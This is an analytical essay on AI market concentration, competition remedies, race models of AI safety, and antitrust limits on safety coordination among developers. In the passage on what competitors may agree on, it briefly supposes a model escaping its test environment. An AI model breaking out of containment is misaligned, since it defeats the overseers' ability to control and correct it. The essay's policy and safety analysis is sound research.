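An assistant is more useful when it can read a person's calendar, search their email and act in other apps, so companies that already own those products have an advantage. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, lists 29 Google products that surround its assistant, including Android, Chrome and Gmail, and 18 for Microsoft. He argues that such companies can distribute and connect their assistants in ways no one else can. His article draws on a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The lists show opportunities for foreclosure more than instances of it. Connecting an assistant to a calendar improves the assistant, but it becomes a competition problem if the calendar's owner denies other assistants the same connection.

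European law already limits how dominant firms can use one product to promote another. Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports that the EU's highest court upheld a €4.1 billion fine on Google in July 2026. The European Commission had found in 2018 that Google abused its dominance through the conditions it attached to Android, such as requiring phone makers that wanted its app store to install its search app and browser too. A requirement to install Gemini would look similar, but an authority would still have to prove that Google was dominant and that the requirement harmed competition between AI assistants.

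The most direct test so far concerns Meta's WhatsApp. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority began to investigate whether Meta had abused its dominance by placing its assistant, Meta AI, inside the messaging app. Meta then announced terms that would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses. In December 2025 Italy issued an interim order requiring Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the exclusion broke EU rules. The interim order and the preliminary view are stronger than allegations, but neither is a final finding.

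Other authorities are using rules that apply before anyone proves an abuse. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose special requirements on the company. The status covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not, at least for now, the Gemini assistant. "Strategic" here refers to a firm's entrenched market position, not to military or political control.

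Control of distribution has not yet decided the market for chatbots. Google owns the most widely used browser and phone operating system, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for more than twice as many people as Gemini in the consumer survey described earlier. People could try ChatGPT by opening a website, without permission from the company that made their phone. An assistant that sends messages, makes payments and controls other apps needs much deeper access, so phone and software companies may have more power over these assistants than they had over chatbots.

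## What a dominant supplier could do, and the remedies proposed

A company that controls a scarce chip or a phone's software can keep rivals out, but the harm to everyone else depends on how it uses that control. Economists can model a supplier that charges too much, but they have much less to say about one that influences politics or threatens to cut off a country's supply. A remedy for high prices may do nothing about either problem.

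### A fee for use and a fee for access

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a small country whose businesses buy AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge two kinds of fee. A usage fee rises with the amount of AI a business uses, like a price per token. An access fee is a fixed sum for using AI at all, like an annual licence.

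The country has two sectors. In the first, many firms sell slightly different products, and AI can replace all their unskilled workers. The second sector cannot use AI, so the displaced workers have to find jobs there. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so unskilled wages fall.

Athey and Scott Morton show that a higher price for AI may not protect the workers it displaces. In a standard trade model it would, because firms would use less AI and employ more people. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a firm either adopts AI and needs no unskilled workers or does not adopt it at all. Once every firm has adopted AI, a slightly higher fee brings back none of the lost jobs, but it raises the prices of the firms' products and sends more money abroad. The displaced workers therefore lose when AI arrives at a low price and may lose again when the supplier raises that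 price, which the paper calls "double harm".

Suppose a clerk earns $3,000 a month until AI takes over the job. The clerk's next-best job pays $2,700, but cheaper products reduce the cost of living by 5 percent, so the new wage buys as much as about $2,840 did before. If the supplier then raises its fees and prices return to their old level, the new wage buys only what $2,700 did before, and the clerk still doesn't have the old job back. In the model, unskilled wages may rise a little after the fee increase, but prices usually rise by more.

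Firms adopt AI even when the country as a whole would be better off without it. Each firm compares its own costs with and without AI and ignores both the fall in wages elsewhere and the money leaving the country.

### Why a cap on one fee may fail

The supplier cannot charge whatever it likes, because a firm can go back to the old method. Let m be the cost of making one unit that way, at the wages that prevail once other firms use AI. Let s be the cost per unit of the skilled labour that a firm still needs with AI, F the firm's other fixed costs, and φ the access fee. Finally, σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. The highest usage fee that firms will accept is then

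p = m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s.

The table uses m = $100, s = $40 and σ = 3, and holds wages and national income fixed.

| Access fee | Highest usage fee per unit | Total cost per unit | Number of firms | Price index, allowing for lost variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $100 | 100% | 100 |
| Equal to F | $31 | $71 | 50% | 100 |
| Three times F | $10 | $50 | 25% | 100 |

The last column stays the same because customers in this model value variety. In the bottom row, each product costs half as much to make as in the top row, but there are only a quarter as many firms, and the two effects cancel exactly. If a regulator capped the usage fee at $10, the supplier could charge an access fee of three times F, and customers would be no better off. If the regulator banned access fees instead, the supplier could raise the usage fee back to $60.

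Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend that a government that regulates AI prices should control both fees. They also want governments to help displaced workers become productive elsewhere, for example by spending more on health care and education and retraining people for jobs in those fields.

### What the result depends on

The model contains no estimates of actual fees, wages or job losses, so it can show that double harm is possible but not how likely or large it is. Several assumptions make double harm more likely in the model, including that the supplier's profits leave the country. If the supplier were domestic, and its profits reached most people through taxes or pensions, high fees would partly move money within the country. Athey and Scott Morton reply that the assumption can also approximate a country where the profits of domestic AI companies go to few people.

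The result also depends on the sector that takes in the displaced workers. If skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other there, higher fees hurt both groups. If that sector needs them in nearly fixed proportions, such as one assistant for every nurse, unskilled workers may gain, because higher fees shrink the sector that uses AI and free skilled workers to work alongside them.

The main model leaves out exports, so it is unclear how the country earns the money to pay its foreign supplier. A real country would have to export something, borrow or sell assets. Athey and Scott Morton leave exports for later work and expect that losing labour-intensive exports, such as call-centre services, would make matters worse.

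Monopoly is the assumption furthest from the current market, where the leading developers still have close competitors. The model therefore describes what might happen if that competition ended. In the example, a supplier that charges no access fee can set a price of $60 because the only alternative is the old method. If a rival sold equally good AI for $20, the supplier could charge no more than $20.

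The economist Catherine Tucker, who was the study's discussant at a conference, published a reply, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). In a podcast interview, Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), she explained that she thinks the harm depends on how AI companies end up making money, which economists have often guessed wrong. In the late 1990s, many worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a place in its browser's menu of "channels". Much like an access fee, this would have raised fixed costs and left fewer creators. The menu soon disappeared, and advertising paid for most of the internet instead.

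Tucker's objection limits the scope of Athey and Scott Morton's model more than it undermines the result. She is right that a monopolist funded by advertising would affect people differently from one that keeps raising its monthly subscription price. But Athey and Scott Morton explicitly study sales to businesses, and advertising is unlikely to pay for the AI that runs a warehouse. For such sales, Tucker says the outcome depends on competition among AI suppliers, competition among their business customers, and how much of a price change those customers pass on.

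### Influence, refusal and dependence

A dominant supplier can get things other than money by threatening to cut off access. Suppose a country gains $50 billion a year from an AI model and pays $20 billion for it. Its government would accept up to $30 billion a year in other losses to keep access, perhaps by dropping a planned tax on the supplier. If a rival offered a model worth $45 billion a year at the same price, the government would accept only up to $5 billion. Close substitutes limit the power to threaten just as they limit prices, provided customers can switch quickly. A hospital system that needs a year to change models is vulnerable for that year, however many rivals there are.

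Dependence can also grow over time. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a country may lose skills and organisations that would be costly to rebuild, which weakens its position the next time it negotiates with the supplier. A hostile government might also gain control of the supplier and care more about damaging the country than about profit. They list these dangers as subjects for research but leave them out of their equations.

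Even if model developers compete, they and their customers can still depend on a single supplier. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the failure of a single company or site could harm critical infrastructure. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines needed to make the smallest chips. A long stoppage at either would affect customers of every leading developer.

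Competition may do even less to limit political influence, because rival companies often want the same tax break or exemption and can lobby for it together. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin margins but are still immensely powerful because their revenues are so large. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the companies could shape what people read and hear as well as spend money on politics. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, compares the danger to the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century, when railway fortunes helped to corrupt American politics. The comparison is a good reason to worry about concentrated wealth, but it does not show how much more influence one dominant AI company would have than three large ones.

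Economists have done little to model the political power a dominant supplier could gain, and Korinek and Vipra's warning about accumulated power has no formal model behind it. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an article on the same research, nevertheless urges policymakers to "act swiftly" to prevent a winner-take-all outcome. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed such risks. Economists say little about political power because their models are limited, not because they have found the danger to be small.

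### Which remedy for which problem

Most of the remedies below come from the law that governs railways, electricity and other utilities. Narechania and Sitaraman apply that law to AI and also propose public provision and cooperatives. Vipra and Korinek proposed the quality standards in the first version of their study, reasoning that customers of a near-monopolist cannot punish poor quality by leaving.

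| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Duty not to discriminate | A supplier refuses or disadvantages customers that compete with its own products | High prices for everyone |
| Regulation of both fees | High prices | Refusal of service; weaker rewards for new models |
| Quality standards | Unsafe or unreliable models that customers cannot avoid | High prices |
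| Separation of layers | A supplier gains by favouring its own products | Monopoly within one layer |
| Data sharing and interoperability | Newcomers lack data; customers find it costly to switch | The cost of chips and training |
| Public provision | Customers depend on a few private suppliers | The cost to taxpayers of keeping up |
| Cooperatives owned by their users | A few shareholders hold the profits and control | Raising enough money |

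A duty not to discriminate is the most direct answer to foreclosure. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies build future applications. But a developer can comply with the duty and still squeeze its rivals. Suppose it charges every legal-research service, including its own, $30 to analyse a case, and each analysis costs it $10. If its own service sells the analysis for $25, that service loses $5 on paper, but the company as a whole makes $15. An independent service that matches the price also loses $5, but has no profit from the underlying model to offset the loss.

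Separation removes the motive for foreclosure by forbidding the developer to own a legal-research service. But it can bring back the double markup, which raised the chatbot subscription from $60 to $80 in the earlier example. Separation is most attractive where the risk of foreclosure is high and common ownership saves little.

Data sharing would mainly help very small entrants, if the web search experiments are a guide. Interoperability would let customers move their records, instructions and software to another supplier with little work. That would make a dominant supplier's price rises and threats less effective, but only if there is another supplier worth moving to.

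Public provision could give customers an alternative to a dominant supplier. A government that trains its own model would have to spend more each year to stay near the frontier, and free open-weight models already limit what developers can charge for older abilities. Public money may therefore achieve more in computing, where customers have fewer alternatives. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models can solve the problem alone, because anyone who runs one still needs chips and usually a cloud provider.

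A duty to serve every customer could prevent a developer from withholding dangerous capabilities from some of them, unless the rule made an exception for safety.

### Early rules or "nothing, at least for now"

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before a monopoly is complete. Antitrust cases take years, and the Google search case is still under appeal after six. Each case also deals with only one company's conduct, and American courts have narrowed the relevant law over the past forty years. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, make the same complaint about technology markets in general. Narechania and Sitaraman add that delay lets companies entrench their political and economic power, which makes weak or no regulation more likely.

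They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because they consider the basic structure of the supply chain fairly stable. This is true of chips and cloud computing, where Nvidia and the same three cloud companies have kept their lead, but less true of models. OpenAI's clear lead of 2023 was gone by the end of 2024, so a rule written around the leading developer of 2023 would soon have needed rewriting. Open-weight models have since taken a large share of use on some platforms.

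Narechania and Sitaraman also expect rules to help innovation, because companies that build on AI models could invest without fearing that a supplier would cut them off. Goldstein and Salib worry about innovation by the model developers. They compare temporary market power to a patent, which rewards an inventor by allowing high prices for a while. They think that even if market power appeared in AI, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". They consider utility-style regulation of price and quality especially harmful.

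Price regulation could stop a developer from training a new model. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 billion, after running costs, from a model that costs $8 billion to train. A price cap that reduces these earnings by 30 percent leaves $7 billion, so the developer does not train the model. Customers pay less for the old model but do not get the new one. Athey and Scott Morton accept that strict limits on profit could weaken the incentive to innovate, even though their economic model supports regulating both fees.

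But a dominant developer's lead, unlike a patent, has no known end date, so the patent comparison holds only while rivals keep catching up. It is also little help in judging rules that barely affect the reward for a good model, such as rules that let customers easily move their files from one cloud provider to another.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to general-purpose models and exclude chips and cloud computing, where Narechania and Sitaraman's case for early rules is strongest. A government could open up access to cloud computing now without regulating model prices.

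### If the boom ends in a crash

Doing nothing is riskier if a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals, as Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in November 2026. He wants regulators to act before that happens. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* explains that large technology companies would be likely to survive because they can afford years of losses on AI, and those that own clouds earn money whenever other developers rent computers.

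An independent developer's financial vulnerability depends on its spending commitments as well as its cash reserves. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a short period without new funding, but a long fall in revenue would be much more dangerous because it would still have to pay for the computing it has committed to buy.

A crash would leave competition authorities with poor choices. American merger guidelines can allow an otherwise unlawful purchase if the company for sale is about to fail and no available buyer would harm competition less. In a crash, Google or Microsoft might be the only bidder with enough cash. An authority that had waited for evidence of monopoly would then have to either accept a more concentrated market or let the company go bankrupt and its capable research team scatter.

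Open-weight models offer some protection, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it after its developer fails. CITP Blog's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that such models could support later innovation, much as assets left over from earlier booms did. But it warns that the conditions that spread the benefits of those booms are missing this time. The models would become outdated, and the surviving companies would own most of the computers needed to run them or train replacements.

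Wheeler's warning supports only some early rules. Strict price regulation before a crash would reduce the income of independent developers, which need it more than Google does, and could bring about the takeovers he fears. Merger rules that cover hiring and licensing deals would be more useful, as would limits on exclusive cloud contracts. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges governments to prepare now to refuse rescues. That would protect taxpayers, but a government would still need a plan for who may buy the failed companies' chips and hire their staff.

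### Four markets, different remedies

Since nobody knows how the market will develop, *Who Wins AI?* by Mozilla senior fellow Gahntz (2026) describes four possibilities. They differ in whether models become interchangeable and whether building a competitive one takes a great deal of capital. The last column of the table applies the remedies discussed above and is not from Gahntz.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most | Most suitable remedies |
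|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Companies that own applications and distribution | Equal access to phones and office software |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | Owners of infrastructure | Merger control; easier cloud switching |
| Specialized Frontiers | No, each field has its own leaders | Little | Companies with data from a particular industry | Data sharing within that industry |
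| Big AI | No | A great deal | The largest technology companies | Non-discrimination, and regulation of both fees if one supplier remains |

In Generic AI, models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. Goldstein and Salib would then be right to leave developers alone, and price regulation would be unnecessary. In Brent Crude AI, models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to produce them. Customers could switch easily, so the main danger would be a merger between two of the few producers. Only Big AI comes close to the monopoly that Athey and Scott Morton model, and Gahntz says it is also the only scenario that would justify the leading laboratories' high valuations.

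Chipmakers and computing providers gain in all four scenarios, which strengthens the case for Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies in those layers. Gahntz recommends that governments require interoperability, make it cheaper to leave a cloud provider, use public purchasing strategically, and attach conditions about market structure to public spending on AI. These policies should help in most or all of the scenarios, and none requires officials to calculate the right price for a token.

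The scenarios can also coexist. Abilities that were new in 2023 are already cheap and widely available, as in Generic AI, while the newest models cost billions of dollars and leave their developers a substantial margin, as in Big AI. A single rule for "AI models" would therefore be too strict for the older ones or too lenient for the newest. A government could limit its strongest measures to frontier models and apply them only if no rival matched the leader within, say, two years. That would put a time limit on Goldstein and Salib's "for now", and officials could then use these powers without first winning a long court case.

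## When competition and safety conflict: race models and antitrust law

Most remedies for market power aim to keep several developers in business. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give nearly the opposite advice for a race to build the first very powerful AI. In their model, each extra team usually makes a disaster more likely, so they would encourage teams to merge. A competition authority would probably try to stop a merger between two of today's three leading developers.

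The two kinds of advice protect people from different harms. A customer who dislikes one developer's prices can buy from another, but choosing a careful developer doesn't protect anyone from a large enough disaster caused by another.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.9, and another has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.6. The second team is less capable but wins with a score of 0.6 to 0.5, and its AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

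In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity". Losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and the team does not care who wins when e is 0.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e). But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would then be riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

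s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. More teams or more enmity lower s. A larger μ raises it, because cutting corners helps less when capabilities differ widely.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
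|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Chance of disaster*

In this model, safety is always highest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is Δ ahead of the second team can choose a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without losing.

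Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. It gets the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5) if it lets the leader win, so it has no reason to race. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without giving the second team a reason to race. Close competition, which keeps prices low in a market, therefore reduces safety in this model. Today's developers are probably nearest to the public case, since anyone can test their released models, although part of each lead is hidden in unreleased ones.

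Adding teams can lower or raise the risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five. In both cases only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With ten teams the chance rises to 17 percent because even strong teams cut their precautions.

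### When second place also pays

In the model, the race has one winner and ends when the first AI appears. These assumptions fit a contest for a decisive strategic advantage better than they fit a market where several developers sell similar AI systems and a follower can overtake the leader next year.

A low e can represent a market in which losing developers still earn money. If a loser gets 80 percent of the winner's payoff, e is 0.2. With five teams and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is then 10 percent if teams know only their own capability and 22 percent if they know everyone's. With two teams and e at 1, the chances are higher, at 33 and 42 percent. Competition policy could therefore reduce the pressure to race even while it adds rivals, if it also narrows the gap between the winner's and losers' payoffs. Rules that stop a leader from shutting followers out of chips or customers might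 do this.

But a low e gives every loser the same payoff. If second place pays well and third place pays nothing, teams near the bottom still have a reason to cut corners. A market with several sellers also has several models that could go wrong. If each of five models has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent, even if nobody races.

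Another assumption that favours monopoly is that precautions slow a team down but cost no money, so a team without rivals would have no reason to skimp on them. A real monopolist might skimp to save money, particularly if its customers had no other supplier. *Racing to the Precipice* contains no estimates of e or μ for real developers, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

Korinek and Vipra generally favour contestable markets but concede that competition may have to yield to safety when the two conflict. Officials would still have to judge how much risk a particular merger or new rival adds.

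### Rivals that make each other worse

Competition can also harm the customers it is supposed to protect. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* describes "toxic competition", in which firms gain by treating their users worse. Its main example is advertising based on tracking people's behaviour. According to Britain's competition authority, firms earn about 70 percent less revenue if they give up such advertising while their rivals continue to use it.

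Suppose a free app earns $10 a year from each user with tracking and $3 without it, and costs $5 a year per user to run. If its owner alone stopped tracking, it would lose $2 a year on each user. A new rival with the same business model would be another company tracking people. AI could make the problem worse by improving companies' profiles of their users and helping companies adjust advertisements to a person's mood.

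Reducing the number of firms would not solve this problem, because a monopolist could also earn more by tracking. The article recommends privacy laws that bind every firm. Rivals could then compete to serve users better. A similar approach could work for AI safety. In the race model, requiring every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.95 would limit the chance of disaster to 5 percent, however many teams took part. Real regulators would find such a rule much harder to enforce, because they cannot measure safety directly and their rules may not reach foreign developers.

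### What competitors may agree on

Without such a rule, developers might try to set limits among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law from 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, so a good motive is no defence. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

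The next table draws on Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, which applies these rules to AI developers.

| Conduct | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|
| One developer pauses by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Developers test each other's models or share reports of safety incidents | Rule of reason; probably lawful |
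| Developers exchange release dates or pricing plans | Risky, because this can help them collude |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails a safety test | Considerable risk of being illegal per se |
| Each developer promises a shared auditor to pause when anyone's model fails | Risky, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| The law requires a pause | Lawful |

Developers can share safety findings and still decide independently what to sell. If one laboratory tells another how its model got out of a test environment, both can fix the flaw and release their models when they like. If they also agree to hold back their next models, customers lose products that at least one of the laboratories might have sold. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in a way that carried less antitrust risk in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Tests of unreleased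 models would be more useful but could reveal commercial plans to a competitor.

The contract and the shared auditor in the table come from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every developer pauses similar work. A shared auditor helps because the decision to pause would rest on independent tests instead of the developers' own judgement. But a failed test at one company would still keep another company's product off the market.

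Even the rule of reason may not protect a pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work, which is close to the reasoning of the race model. Joint safety tests can count as a benefit to competition because they give customers better products, but preventing a disaster that would mostly hurt people who are not customers is harder to fit into the analysis.

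If a court found that an illegal pause had cost 50 million subscribers $1 each a month for a year, the damages would be $600 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $1.8 billion. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify officials of a joint research project can limit their liability to the actual loss, and courts must judge the project under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks the act probably covers joint safety tests but may not cover pauses, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. He suggests an exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary, open to review and demonstrably linked to a safety risk.

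American officials also withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for projects that were very unlikely to harm competition. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another covered research projects with at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers would probably have struggled to qualify for either, but the guidelines also explained how officials would judge projects outside the zones.

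### A delay, a speed limit and a ceiling

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI progress in three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

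*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) turns to legislation. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also suggests slowing AI-run research by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Developers that obeyed such a law would not be making an agreement with one another, so their compliance would not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

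Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay raises little antitrust concern because Anthropic decided on it alone. It would be much riskier if Anthropic had made it conditional on OpenAI's promise to do the same.

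The delay may also do little to slow dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone them by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay could still have a substantial commercial cost, since a company that releases a product later can lose six weeks of sales while it continues research on the next one.

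The waiting period before a developer may use a model for research could matter more than the start date of one training run. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland expects would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. He expects the 60-to-90-day version would postpone it by about two months. Both estimates come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain.

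In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people, rather than how fast it develops. They credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But they want the laboratories to agree on capability limits, with safeguards required before each increase, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

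This proposal is the most vulnerable to challenge under section 1 if the developers carry it out themselves. Agreeing not to improve a product beyond a set level restricts what customers can buy, much as agreeing to make fewer units does. If Congress set the same ceiling, developers could obey it without breaking antitrust law. They can also lobby for it together, because American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition.

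A speed limit could prolong the leader's advantage, while a ceiling would let the follower catch up once the leader reached it. With steady exponential growth, an agreement that halved both developers' growth rates would stretch a six-month lead to twelve months, giving the leader twice as long to profit from being ahead. Either policy could also keep small developers out if the safeguards required at each step were expensive.

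### The dispute over an exemption

The September essay soon became evidence in a lawsuit. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

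On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes this as a potential harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

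The plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Their public evidence shows that the companies discussed slowing down and that at least three of them were in contact, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to release weaker models. A court could reasonably ask what each company promised to do and whether it would have acted differently alone. Anthropic's later delay does not answer either question, since a company can slow down for its own reasons.

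The developers' best argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty can prevent even lawful cooperation. A company may avoid sharing a useful safety finding if it fears years of litigation. In the race model, a developer that takes more care on its own may also lose to a less careful rival. The case for an exemption is strongest for sharing information. A 2015 law already exempts companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for risks from frontier models. Felstead supports the draft, which would cover exchanges of "information or assistance" but not clearly a joint pause.

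Some developers want much more than this. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies want protection from competitors.

Hanley and Rao (2026) made a similar objection in October in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

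Anthropic's position gives it a motive to preserve the current ranking, but that does not prove this is its aim. Anthropic gives something up by delaying, and Amodei wants binding laws and outside evaluators as well as talks among companies. The objection is a stronger reason to keep the developers from writing the terms of an agreement to slow down, because such an agreement can protect the leaders from competition even if everyone who signs it is sincere.

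Many antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but thought advice from officials would help. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would probably respond to a specific plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The panel was small and the Chamber, a business lobby, chose its members, so the answers are more useful for their reasoning than as a poll. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

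Congress had not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued in September, and the Chamber's experts were still discussing one as a proposal in mid-November. A White House accord has encouraged developers to admit embedded evaluators, but it does not legally require them to do so and would not by itself protect an agreement to slow down. Officials could issue guidance without waiting for Congress. This would reduce the risk of a government case, but private plaintiffs, who bring most American antitrust suits, could still sue.
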